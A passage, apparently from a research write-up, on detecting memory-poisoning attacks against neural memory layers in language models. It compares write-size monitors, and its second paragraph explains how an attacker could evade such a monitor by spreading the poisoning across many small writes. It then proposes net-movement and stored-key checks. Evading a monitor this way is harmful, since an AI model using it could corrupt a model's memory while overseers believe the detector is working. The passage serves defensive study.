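Surprise requires a different measurement. The layer already computes every gradient, so recording the write size would add little work. Such a monitor would notice the first copies of the hostile toy token. It would also react to the account number, a change of subject or the first page of a document, when the memory still holds its starting weights. The closest measured comparison is another of Bonetto's baselines, which monitored the length of internal vectors in Mamba and had an F1 of 0.56. (Its published error rates don't fit together either.)

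An attacker who knew about the monitor could avoid large writes. In the toy memory with a step size of 0.1 and plain squared error, suppose each planted token has a target value only 0.5 below what the memory currently returns. Every write is then 0.1, and 20 tokens move the weight from 1 to −1. This would also get past a Huber threshold of 0.5. Real text may not allow such fine control over values. Still, an attacker has to lower ρ to clear Mamba's state quickly, whereas a series of small writes can completely change a neural memory.

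A better monitor would compare the memory with its state some tokens earlier. When the hostile token repeated, all of its writes moved the weight in the same direction. The weight's net movement was less than a quarter of the combined size of the writes when the token alternated with its opposite. A high ratio of net movement to total writing would therefore reveal repeated writes in one direction, even if each were small. A harmless document that keeps to one subject might also have a high ratio.

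The monitor could also keep a few earlier keys and check whether the memory still returns the right values for them. This would separate many rare facts from attacks, because storing an account number under a new key barely changes what the memory returns for old keys, while an erasing token has to change the value returned for at least one of them. The stored keys would take up space, and the monitor would detect damage only to the associations it had kept. A legitimate correction to the payment date later in the report would also raise an alarm.
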